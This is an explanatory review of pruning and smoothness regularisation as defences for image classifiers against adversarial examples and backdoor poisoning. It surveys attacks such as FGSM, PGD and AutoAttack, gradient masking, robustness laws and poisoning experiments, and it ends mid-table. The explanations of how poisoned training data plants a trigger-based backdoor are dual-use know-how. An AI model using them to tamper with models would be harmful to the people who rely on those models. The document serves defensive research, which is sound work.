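# Network pruning and smoothness regularisation as defences against adversarial examples and backdoors

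## Adversarial examples, backdoors and the two kinds of defence

Researchers have proposed network pruning and smoothness regularisation as defences against adversarial examples and backdoors. Pruning deletes parts of a neural network. Smoothness regularisation adds a term to the training loss that penalises large changes in the output when the input changes slightly. Both methods originated outside security. Engineers prune mainly to make networks smaller and reduce the computation they need, and they regularise mainly to get better results on new data.

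The attacks also come in two kinds. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and on purpose, at test time, so that a trained network gets it wrong. A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants during training, and it makes the network give the attacker's chosen output whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, is present. The case for pruning and smoothing is that both failures might come from something surplus, either capacity that the network does not need or sensitivity that it would be better without. Removing the surplus would then remove the failure. (How much overfitting has to do with adversarial examples is a matter of dispute.)

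### How a classifier works

Much of the research uses image classifiers, often tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as "frog" and "truck". Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so the network receives 3,072 numbers, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. These pass through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of adjustable numbers, called weights, and then applies a simple function to each result, such as replacing negative values with zero. Each resulting value is the activity of one neuron. In image networks, many of the weights are in filters, small grids that slide across the picture, each detecting one local pattern. The last layer produces ten scores, one per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer.

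Training measures how wrong that answer is with a single number, the loss. The usual loss, cross-entropy, converts the scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. The gradient is the list of derivatives of the loss, which show how fast the loss would rise if each adjustable number went up a little. Training computes the gradient with respect to the weights and moves them a small step in the opposite direction, many thousands of times. The gradient can also be computed with respect to the input, where it shows which pixels to lighten or darken to increase the loss. Most attacks start from this input gradient. An input-gradient penalty is a training term that increases with the size of this gradient, so training keeps it small.

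A network's capacity is the range of functions it can represent, which grows roughly with the number of weights. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with between 6 million and 316 million weights, while CIFAR-10 itself has only 50,000 training pictures. A network this large can fit incidental details of its training pictures as well as what frogs generally look like, and it then does worse on pictures it has not seen, which is called overfitting. Regularisation is anything engineers add to training to discourage overfitting, typically a penalty on complicated solutions.

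### Two ways to make a network fail

Any picture of a frog turns into a picture of a truck if the attacker may change enough of it, so a claim about adversarial examples needs a budget. Researchers state the budget as a limit on the size of the change, and they measure the size with one of three norms:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change. With a budget of 8/255, every pixel may change, but no colour value by more than 8 of its 255 steps.
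- The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the total squared change. With a budget of 0.5, one colour value may move by half its range, or all 3,072 may move by about 2.3 steps each.
- The ℓ0 norm is the number of pixels changed. With a budget of 1, a single pixel may take any colour.

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unmodified test inputs, and robust accuracy is accuracy when an attacker may change every test input within the budget. Robust accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the budget. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) averaged the robust accuracy of the defended CIFAR-10 networks listed on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for such defences. The average was 53.44% for the 98 networks at the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and 76.36% for the 20 at the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Most of that gap is probably due to the ℓ2 attacker being weaker. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by the full 8/255 produces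 a change with an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

A backdoor attacker acts earlier, during training. The attacker might, for instance, add pictures carrying a small mark to the training set, all with the label the attacker wants. The network learns the real task but also learns to associate the mark with that label. The mark is called the trigger, and if it is one pixel or a small group of pixels, the result is a pixel backdoor. An adversarial change usually has to be computed separately for each picture, whereas a trigger is typically fixed in advance and works on nearly any picture. The network behaves normally on pictures without the trigger, so a buyer who checks only clean accuracy will not notice the backdoor. A defender wants to lower the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the network gives the attacker's chosen output,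 without losing clean accuracy.

Turning one pixel from black to white is a change of size 1 in ℓ0, but in ℓ∞ its size is the whole pixel range, about 32 times the usual limit. Its ℓ2 norm is 1.73, nearly the same as that of the faint change spread over the entire picture. A defence that works against faint changes everywhere therefore won't necessarily work against a single bright pixel, so researchers have had to test input-gradient penalties on pixel triggers separately.

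### Pruning

Pruning after training takes three steps. The engineer first scores every weight by how important it seems to be to the network. The simplest score is the weight's absolute value. The engineer then sets the lowest-scoring weights to zero. This usually lowers accuracy somewhat, so the last step is fine-tuning, a shorter round of training in which the remaining weights adjust to the removal of the others.

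Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, put the underlying problem in one line. Sparsity is the share of weights that pruning has removed. If a network has *p* weights and the target sparsity is *s*, pruning may keep *k* = *p*(1 − *s*) of them, and the task is to find the best mask *m*, a list of zeros and ones that shows which:

$$\min_{\|m\|_0 \le k}\ \sum_i L(\theta \odot m,\ x_i,\ y_i)$$

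Here θ stands for the weights, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, *L* is the loss, and the sum runs over the training pictures *x* with their labels *y*. The ℓ0 norm is the same count as before, applied to weights instead of pixels. A network with 10 million weights at 90% sparsity keeps 1 million, and there are far too many ways to choose that million to try them all. Pruning methods therefore use scores as a shortcut, and pruning defences differ mostly in what they score. They also differ in timing. Some prune before or during training, and some repeat the cycle of pruning and fine-tuning until they reach the target.

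Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero anywhere in a matrix, which leaves the matrix the same shape. Structured pruning removes whole neurons, filters or layers, so the matrices shrink. Two networks pruned to the same sparsity can therefore differ considerably in what they are still able to compute.

### Measuring smoothness on one matrix

Smoothness regularisation penalises a quantity, and the several quantities in use are easy to confuse. A layer that copies four inputs to four outputs shows how they differ. Its weight matrix is the 4×4 identity, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

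The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Here there are four ones, so it is √4 = 2. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Copying doesn't stretch any vector, so the spectral norm here is 1. The spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm, because the Frobenius norm includes the stretching in every direction and the spectral norm includes only the worst. An attacker can pick the direction, so the worst one matters. The Frobenius norm is much easier to compute, though, which helps explain why so many penalties use it.

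The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs. For the copying layer it is the identity matrix at every input, while for a CIFAR-10 classifier it has 10 rows and 3,072 columns and changes from picture to picture. A Lipschitz constant is an upper limit, valid for all inputs, on how much the output can change per unit change of input. The copying layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the ℓ2 norm. If a whole classifier had that constant, an ℓ2 change of 0.5 to the input could move its list of scores by at most 0.5, and the gap between any two scores by at most about 0.71. A picture whose top score leads the next by more than 0.71 would then keep its predicted class under every attack within that budget, including attacks not yet invented. A small Jacobian at the training pictures gives no such guarantee, because it describes the network only at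 those points.

Pruning and smoothing are separate strategies because a smaller network is not necessarily a smoother one. In the same matrix, setting one of the four ones to zero lowers the Frobenius norm to 1.73 but leaves the spectral norm at 1. Pruning can even raise the spectral norm. The 2×2 matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has a spectral norm of about 1.41, and replacing the −1 with zero raises it to about 1.62, because the deleted weight had been cancelling part of the other weights' effect.

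### Testing a defence

Robust accuracy is hard to measure because it depends on the worst change within the budget, and nobody can check every possible change for a large network. Researchers instead run an attack and count the pictures that the network still classifies correctly. An attack can fail even when a harmful change exists, so this count can overstate robust accuracy but cannot understate it. Weaker attacks are likely to overstate it more.

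The attack that needs the least computation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), calculates the input gradient once and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. It works well where the loss is nearly linear in the input. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recalculates the gradient after each, and brings the image back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it. PGD is much stronger, but its result depends on settings such as the step size, and a defender who wants the defence to succeed may choose them badly.

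AutoAttack removes that choice by using a fixed suite of four attacks, and a picture counts as robust only if it survives all of them. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. The third (FAB) looks for the smallest change that flips the answer, and the fourth (Square) searches by trial and error, without gradients. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), one training method scored 51.31% under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. Testing with only one attack from the suite can overstate robustness far more. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), a face classifier with a privacy defence kept 88.8% accuracy under Square, but only 16.9% under FAB, 0.9% under each version of PGD and zero over the whole suite.

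Weak tests are most misleading when a defence causes gradient masking, which makes gradients useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples remain close to the original input. Suppose an engineer multiplies all ten of a network's final scores by 1,000. The network's answers stay the same, so every adversarial example that worked before still works. But on a picture that the network classifies correctly with a reasonable lead, the probability of the right class is now so close to 1 that the computed loss is flat and its gradient is zero. FGSM and PGD then have no gradient to follow, and a test with either would show a large gain in robustness although the network is no more robust than before. Smoothness penalties need particular care because they are designed to shrink gradients. A smaller gradient may mean that adversarial examples are now further from the original picture, or only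 that the gradient no longer leads to them.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) is the standard warning that a defence can appear stronger than it is. The remedy is to test the defence with an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of how it works. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) used both ordinary and adaptive attacks to test their own defence, which adds random noise to each picture and then filters it. Under an ordinary ℓ∞ attack, accuracy was 0.2% without the defence and 36.5% with it. Under an attack designed to cope with randomness, the defended network's accuracy was 18.9%, still well above 0.2% but only about half of what the ordinary attack had shown.

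According to *AMRM-Pure* (2026), several studies have found that AutoAttack also overestimates defences that clean up pictures with an image-generating diffusion model, because these defences obscure the gradients. RobustBench excludes defences that rely on randomness or on an optimisation loop at test time. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) explains that this is because adaptive attacks often break such defences, and evaluating them properly takes more care and money. For the networks it accepts, RobustBench lists the AutoAttack score beside the lowest score under any known attack.

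### Adversarial training as the standard of comparison

The defence that has held up best under such tests is adversarial training, which means training on inputs that an attack has modified during training. In the notation used above, with *f* for the network and δ for the attacker's change, it solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\ y\big)\Big]$$

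The inner part finds a harmful change to each picture, usually with ten steps of PGD, and the outer part adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the changed picture correctly. The inner attack must be strong. When *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* used plain FGSM instead, at the larger budget of 12/255, the resulting networks had 80.23% accuracy on clean pictures and 0.00% under AutoAttack.

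The copy of RobustBench from April 2026 gives these results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Adversarial training, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same 2024 network with MeanSparse added | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
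| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |

MeanSparse, which is added to a finished network, suppresses small variations inside it, and k-winners-take-all lets only the most active neurons in a layer pass on their values. Both resemble pruning because they set some values to zero. MeanSparse seemed to add 1.57 points to the best network's score, but an adaptive attack brought the score slightly below what it had been without MeanSparse. A more thorough attack cut the score of k-winners-take-all by more than half.

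In 2025 Wu, Song and colleagues reported a somewhat higher figure outside the leaderboard, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. Their model, also adversarially trained, reached 74.97% robust accuracy in their own AutoAttack test and 95.76% clean accuracy. A new defence on CIFAR-10 therefore has to be compared with a robust accuracy of roughly 74 or 75%, though one that needs little compute could be worth having at a lower figure.

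Adversarial training takes a lot of computing. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that ten attack steps make each training iteration require about nine times as much computation, and they also trained their best network on 300 million synthetic pictures. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy too, by an average of 7.59 points compared with ordinary networks of the same or similar design, according to Bunzel. Even with more computing, networks will not classify all of the remaining quarter of the pictures correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to their training runs and predicted that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. People shown the pictures that AutoAttack had produced against their best network also scored about 90%, because the attack had altered about one picture in ten so much that the original label no longer fitted. That small study suggests that the realistic maximum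 robust accuracy at 8/255 is about 90%.

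## The argument that overfitting makes networks vulnerable

According to this argument, a network with spare capacity fits accidental details of its training pictures as well as the features that pictures in each class share. The position of its decision boundary, the surface in input space where the predicted class changes, is then partly arbitrary near the data. An attacker searches close to a real picture for a point on the wrong side of that boundary. A network with less capacity, or one whose output changes less steeply, should therefore have fewer such points for the attacker to find.

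The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* calls overfitting an "obvious first guess" at why adversarial examples exist. It compares an overfitted network to a hastily written program that passes its test suite but has bugs in whatever the tests did not cover.

The first step of the argument is only partly right. Large networks often reach zero error on their training images, so they must have stored a good deal of accidental detail. But Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) point out in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that in ordinary training this doesn't obviously reduce accuracy on new images. If overfitting explains adversarial examples, it must be a kind that doesn't show up in accuracy on clean images.

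The same essay describes an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues showing how this could happen. They trained a network to distinguish points on two concentric high-dimensional spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3. The network's decision boundary was an ellipsoid. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 10 million new ones, yet most of the ellipsoid's axes were too short or too long, so along them the boundary lay inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one.

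Both findings can be true because, in many dimensions, the length of a random point is spread over all the axes. If the boundary is Σ *aᵢxᵢ*² = 1, the sum for a typical point is close to the average of the *aᵢ* times the squared radius, so the network classifies nearly every point correctly as long as that average is between about 0.59 (1/1.69) and 1. Individual *aᵢ* can be far outside this range, and an attacker can cause an error by moving a point along its sphere towards one of those axes. The boundary is poorly determined, as the second step requires, but the network hasn't overfitted in the usual sense.

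Nobody disputes the third step, since PGD is such a search. Most of the disagreement is about whether reducing a network's capacity or steepness would help.

### Linear classifiers have adversarial examples too

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the main cause is not excess flexibility at all. They started from a linear score, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every input value by the full budget, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the score rises by the budget times the average absolute weight times the number of weights. For a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 values, an average weight of 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, that is

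$$\frac{8}{255} \times 0.01 \times 3072 \approx 0.96$$

Each value contributes only about 0.0003. If the signs of the changes were random, most contributions would cancel, and the score would typically move by about 0.017, which is about 55 times less. This is why a classifier can handle random noise well and still fail under attack. The calculation holds even if the weights are the best possible ones for the task, so it does not depend on overfitting.

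Goodfellow and his co-authors also trained a small model, a logistic regression (a linear score converted to a probability), to separate 3s from 7s in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 28 by 28 pixels. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% under FGSM with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25. That budget is eight times the usual one for CIFAR-10, but MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and people can still read the digits. On all ten digits, a shallow linear classifier was more vulnerable to the attack than a deep maxout network, which has more capacity. Their error rates were 99.9% and 89.4%.

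A radial basis function (RBF) network is also shallow, but its response fades with distance from a central point instead of growing without limit in some direction. It misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for the maxout network. The shape of the function seems to have mattered more than its capacity.

A defence has to reduce the attacker's effect relative to the right class's lead over the wrong one, which is harder than reducing the effect alone. Smoothing shrinks the weights, which by the formula reduces the attacker's effect. But halving every weight, and any constant term, also halves the lead, so the attack succeeds on the same pictures as before. Pruning has the same difficulty. Removing 90% of the 3,072 weights cuts the attacker's effect to about 0.096, but if the evidence was spread evenly over the picture,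 the lead also falls tenfold.

The linear account describes deep networks only roughly. Many of them divide input space into regions and are linear within each one, and under the linear account a picture and its FGSM version should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the line between the two crosses many regions, and that there are considerably more crossings in the FGSM direction than in a random one. So linearity doesn't fully explain why deep networks are vulnerable. The logistic regression result still shows that a classifier can be vulnerable without spare capacity.

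### Errors that separate networks share

Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that a change computed for one network also fools others with a different design or different training data. This would be surprising if the examples came from the accidents of one training run, because a second network should have different accidents. Goodfellow and colleagues computed adversarial digits for the maxout network and gave them to the shallow linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. Choosing at random among the nine wrong digits would give about 11%.

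If the vulnerability came from accidents of how each network overfitted, averaging several networks should also cancel it, but averaging barely helped. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks, trained from different random starting points, had an error rate of 91.1% when the attack targeted the whole ensemble and 87.9% when it targeted only one member.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed an explanation. A feature, in their terms, is any function *f* that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after an attacker has changed the picture within the budget:

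$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\, f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\,\big[\inf_{\delta}\ y\, f(x+\delta)\big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful non-robust feature helps predict the correct class, but a small change to the image can add or remove it. It might be a faint texture that really is more common in pictures of trucks than in pictures of frogs. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so the network uses such features whenever they help. Two networks trained on similar data will then learn similar non-robust features, and an attack on them will work on both networks.

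Their main experiment tested this. For each training picture, they chose a new class at random, added a small adversarial change that made an ordinary network predict that class, and relabelled the picture to match. For example, a picture of a frog that the network now classified as a truck was labelled "truck", although it still looked like a frog to a person. A new network trained only on these apparently mislabelled pictures had good accuracy on the original, unmodified test set. The adversarial changes were almost the only thing that connected the pictures with their labels, so they must have carried information about what real trucks look like rather than merely exploiting quirks of the first network.

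In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues modified the training images to contain mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these images, without any adversarial examples, produced a network with good robust accuracy. Vulnerability therefore comes at least partly from the data.

If non-robust features make networks vulnerable, pruning may not remove the vulnerability, because a method designed to preserve clean accuracy is likely to keep the features that contribute to it. The contribution of non-robust features to clean accuracy would also help to explain why adversarial training lowers it by several points.

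The experiment does not show that all adversarial examples work this way, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran has constructed some that do not. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one set of weights, and separates them from examples that add or remove features of the data. The overfitting argument could still hold for the bugs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions the other half of the account, that non-robust features are useful. In either case, the transfer results are hard to explain as an accident, but adversarial examples could still have a mixture of causes.

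### Why a smooth fit needs many parameters

The next objection reverses the argument by implying that networks may need spare capacity to be robust. In a 2018 exchange reproduced in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Paul Christiano guessed that a network would have to be larger to classify all slightly altered pictures correctly than to classify most of them correctly. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved a broadly similar theorem in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*.

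Suppose a model with *p* parameters has to fit *n* training points, each with *d* input values. The labels contain noise, with variance σ², which no function of the input could predict. If the model's average squared error on the training points is below σ² by some margin ε, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant satisfies

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \ge\ \tilde{\Omega}\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}\right)$$

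where the symbol Ω̃ hides constants and logarithms. Fitting the points at all takes roughly *n* parameters, while fitting them smoothly, with a Lipschitz constant that stays bounded, takes roughly *nd*.

The theorem has three main assumptions. The parameters must not be extremely large, and the output must depend on them smoothly. The labels must contain noise, because without it a small, smooth and perfect classifier might exist. The inputs must also satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value at almost all random inputs. For a function with Lipschitz constant *L*, the probability that its value is more than *t* from its mean must be at most 2exp(−*dt*²/2*cL*²), where *c* is a constant. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere have this property. The theorem also covers inputs drawn from a mixture of such distributions,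 even if the mixture itself lacks the property.

In outline, the proof starts by giving the *n* points random labels of +1 and −1. A fixed function with Lipschitz constant *L* takes nearly the same value almost everywhere, so it is unlikely to match random labels, and the probability that it matches all of them is at most about exp(−*nd*/*L*²). A model with *p* parameters can represent roughly exp(*p*) noticeably different functions, again ignoring logarithms, so the probability that any of them fits is at most about exp(*p* − *nd*/*L*²). This is tiny unless *p* is at least *nd*/*L*², or equivalently, unless *L* is at least √(*nd*/*p*).

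For CIFAR-10, *n* is 50,000 and *d* is 3,072, so *nd* is about 154 million. Without the unknown constants, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is about 3.9 for a network with 10 million weights. Pruning 90% of the weights leaves 1 million and raises the bound by a factor of √10 (about 3.16), to about 12.4. Bubeck and Sellke also proved a version for sparse models, in which the number of nonzero weights replaces *p* and the original size appears only inside a logarithm. Training a large network and then choosing the best weights to keep therefore does not avoid the law, and pruning can work against smoothness.

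However, the law gives only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. An ordinary network's constant may be far above that bound, and pruning could lower the constant while raising the bound. A large network is not necessarily smooth either, since ordinary training can leave it with no robust accuracy at all. The law also applies only to models whose training error is below the level set by noise in the labels, so it may not apply to a pruned network that fits less closely or to a network whose training stops early.

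Bubeck and Sellke note that the law concerns only the steepest slope, and that a function can fit all the points while its average squared gradient is exponentially small. A smoothness penalty on the average gradient can therefore appear to work while the function remains very steep in places.

Isoperimetry is probably the least realistic assumption for real pictures. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that without it the floor drops to the order of √(*n*/*p*), with no dependence on the number of input values. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) explains that the floor drops because, for functions with moderate Lipschitz constants in many dimensions, isoperimetry limits how far values stray from the mean much more tightly than a general bound does. In the CIFAR-10 example, pruning would still raise the floor by a factor of √10, from about 0.07 to 0.22, but floors this low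 rule out very little.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with published experiments on MNIST, in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. After accounting for digits varying in far fewer than 784 independent ways, they put the law's prediction at 1 to 10 million parameters. They call the comparison highly speculative, and it also mixes norms, since the theorem uses ℓ2 and the experiments used ℓ∞. The law's prediction is still closer to the experimental results than the classical rule of one parameter per training point, which would suggest some tens of thousands.

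### Overfitting during adversarial training

So far the evidence is mostly against the overfitting argument, but overfitting clearly does reduce robustness in one setting, adversarial training. Rice and colleagues trained networks adversarially on CIFAR-10 and used ten steps of PGD at 8/255 to measure robust accuracy on test pictures throughout training. It peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first planned cut in the learning rate (the size of the training steps), then fell to 48.6%, while robust accuracy on the training pictures kept improving. They named this robust overfitting.

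It also appeared on other datasets and under other budgets:

| Dataset and budget | Best robust accuracy | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers), ℓ∞ 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Saving the network at its best point gave plain adversarial training nearly all the improvements that newer methods had claimed over it. One of those methods, TRADES, had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6%. When Rice and colleagues repeated its training, they got 55.9% at the best point and 49.4% at the end.

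This supports the first part of the argument, since fitting the training set too closely makes these networks easier to attack, but it gives much less support to the proposed cure. Changing the size of the network did not remove robust overfitting. Penalties on the weights and several ways of varying the training images reduced it to different degrees, but none alone beat stopping training early. Extra unlabelled images helped somewhat, though the results varied widely from one point in training to the next.

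Bubeck and Sellke cite the finding as consistent with their law. If steepness comes from fitting noisy labels, a network whose training stops before it fits the noise need not become steep. On that reading, the vulnerability comes from how closely the network fits its training data, and a smaller network trained to fit just as closely would be more vulnerable.

### Backdoors and room to memorise

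The argument is stronger for backdoors. A network that learns a backdoor has to learn it in addition to its real task, so it needs spare capacity. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) turned this idea into a theorem for two-class problems.

They define memorisation capacity relative to a set of available classifiers, a correct classifier and a distribution of natural inputs. A classifier can memorise *k* separate sets of inputs on top of the real task if, for every way of labelling each set +1 or −1, some available classifier gives the sets those labels and still agrees with the correct classifier on natural inputs with probability 1. The memorisation capacity is the largest *k* for which such sets exist. For backdoors, the relevant sets are those an attacker can produce by adding a permitted trigger to natural inputs.

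Some trigger allows a successful backdoor if and only if this capacity is at least one. This result holds when the learner picks a classifier with the fewest training errors. The number of poisoned examples the attacker needs depends on the complexity of the classifiers and the desired success rate, but not on the number of clean examples. Adding clean data therefore lowers the share of poisoned data without stopping the attack.

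Their main example is a linear classifier with *d* inputs whose natural data vary in only *s* directions. Its memorisation capacity is at least *d* − *s*. Suppose that one corner pixel is black, with the value zero, in every natural picture. The weight on that pixel never affects a natural picture, so clean data leave it undetermined. A few poisoned pictures with a white corner and the attacker's label are then enough to set it, and the result is a pixel backdoor with no loss of clean accuracy. Deleting that weight would remove the backdoor, again at no cost in accuracy, which is the best case for pruning. (Fine-pruning relies on the related idea that backdoors occupy neurons which clean data leave idle.)

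A classifier can have spare capacity to memorise exceptions even when natural data fill the whole input space. Manoj and Blum consider classifiers on the interval from 0 to 1 that can switch between the classes up to *d* times, when the correct classifier switches *s* times. The memorisation capacity is at least (*d* − *s*)/2, rounded down, because each memorised exception takes one switch into the wrong class and another back. With ten switches available and four needed, an attacker can plant three exceptions. The capacity is zero, however, for linear boundaries through the origin when the data fill a convex region around it.

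The theorem gives less guidance on how much to prune. It only distinguishes zero capacity from any positive amount, and a large network probably still has plenty of spare capacity after losing 90% of its weights. Manoj and Blum have another result that is closer to smoothness regularisation. If a linear classifier's weights have a limited norm and the triggers are smaller than the gap between the classes, no setting of the weights can fit both the clean data and enough poisoned examples with the required margin. Fitting both would take a steep change in output over a short distance, which requires weights larger than the limit allows. The training loss therefore stays above zero, so the defender can tell that something is wrong.

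Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor learning curves*, measured how regularisation affects the learning of backdoors. They trained classifiers on the loss

$$L_{\text{clean}}(w) + \beta\, L_{\text{poisoned}}(w) + \lambda\,\Omega(w)$$

where Ω is a penalty on the weights, typically their squared norm, and λ sets its strength. They raised β from 0, where the poisoned examples have no influence, to 1, where they count in full. The backdoor learning curve plots the loss on triggered test inputs, measured against the attacker's chosen labels, for each value of β. A curve that drops quickly means that the classifier learns the backdoor easily, and its slope at β = 0 gives a single number for comparing classifiers.

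Most of the tests used linear classifiers and support vector machines on pairs of classes, such as 7 against 1 or aeroplane against frog, with 1,500 training pictures per pair. The triggers included a 3-by-3-pixel patch on MNIST and an 8-by-8 patch on CIFAR-10. Stronger regularisation made the curves flatter. Cinà and colleagues found a range of intermediate settings with high clean accuracy and low attack success. A larger or more visible trigger narrowed that range, and a larger share of poisoned examples made the curves steeper.

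A linear classifier shows why the size of the trigger matters. Suppose the trigger turns black pixels white and has to overcome a lead of 2 in the classifier's score. With nine pixels, each needs an extra weight of about 0.22, which adds 0.44 to the squared norm of the weights. With 36 pixels, each needs only about 0.056, which adds 0.11, so the larger trigger incurs a quarter of the penalty. A single pixel would need a weight of 2 and add 4, so in this simple model a weight penalty works best against the smallest triggers. The experiments are consistent with this model. The weights of linear classifiers usually grew as the classifiers learned the backdoor, and on MNIST the poisoned classifier had large weights in the corner where the trigger was.

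For deep networks the evidence is thinner. Cinà and colleagues fine-tuned two image networks, ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50, on ten classes of photographs, and treated a smaller network or fewer epochs (passes through the training data) as lower complexity:

| Network | Epochs | Attack success, 5% poisoned | Attack success, 15% poisoned | Clean accuracy, 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 | 41.6% | 88.0% | 95.9% |
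| ResNet-18 | 50 | 52.6% | 88.9% | 97.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | 72.0% | 94.4% | 97.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 80.7% | 95.1% | 98.8% |

The smaller network with less training was harder to backdoor, but its clean accuracy was about three points lower. Its attack success rate was still 41.6%, and most of its advantage disappeared when the attacker poisoned 15% of the data. None of the four combined high clean accuracy with low attack success, though some of the simpler classifiers did.

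Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023), in *Mithridates*, had more success with larger models by searching over ordinary training settings. They measured resistance as the smallest share of poisoned data at which the network's accuracy on the attacker's task rises sharply. Since a defender doesn't know which trigger to expect, they ran the search with one chosen to be easy to learn, covering 5 to 10% of each input, and assumed that realistic triggers would be harder. The settings they found increased resistance to several kinds of backdoor by a factor of three to five, with a small loss of accuracy. An attacker then has to poison three to five times as much data, which may be difficult when the data comes from many users but much easier when one source supplies a large part of it.

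## Pruning networks trained on ordinary images

The version of the pruning defence that needs the least computation starts with a network trained only on ordinary images, removes part of it, and fine-tunes the rest on ordinary images. Because it uses no adversarial examples, it avoids the most computationally demanding part of adversarial training, and it also produces a smaller network. Published experiments have given conflicting results on whether it makes a network harder to fool, largely because some researchers used much stronger attacks than others.

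### Gains under a single-step attack

In *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018), Guo and colleagues removed the smallest individual weights from four kinds of ordinarily trained network, including a small fully connected one and a ResNet. According to *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries* (Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle, 2021), the sparse networks consistently did better than the dense ones against FGSM, a single-step attack. Guo and colleagues also ran another ℓ∞ attack and two ℓ2 attacks. But they used one budget and one pruning method, and Merkle and colleagues conclude that the results support no general claim about robustness.

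In *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, Jordao and Pedrini (2021) made the stronger claim that pruning could serve as a defence in its own right. They removed whole filters, layers or both from three networks trained on CIFAR-10, then fine-tuned each network for 200 epochs on clean images. Filter pruning removed 10% of the filters in ResNet56, a 56-layer network. The table shows the change in accuracy from the unpruned network, in percentage points. The FGSM budget was 8/255.

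| Network | What they removed | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet56 | Filters | +0.60 | +3.68 |
| ResNet56 | Layers | +0.84 | +3.20 |
| ResNet56 | Both | −0.60 | +0.36 |
| MobileNetV2 | Filters | +0.37 | +0.64 |
| MobileNetV2 | Layers | +0.15 | +1.44 |
| MobileNetV2 | Both | +0.17 | +1.05 |
| VGG16 | Filters | +0.89 | −2.21 |

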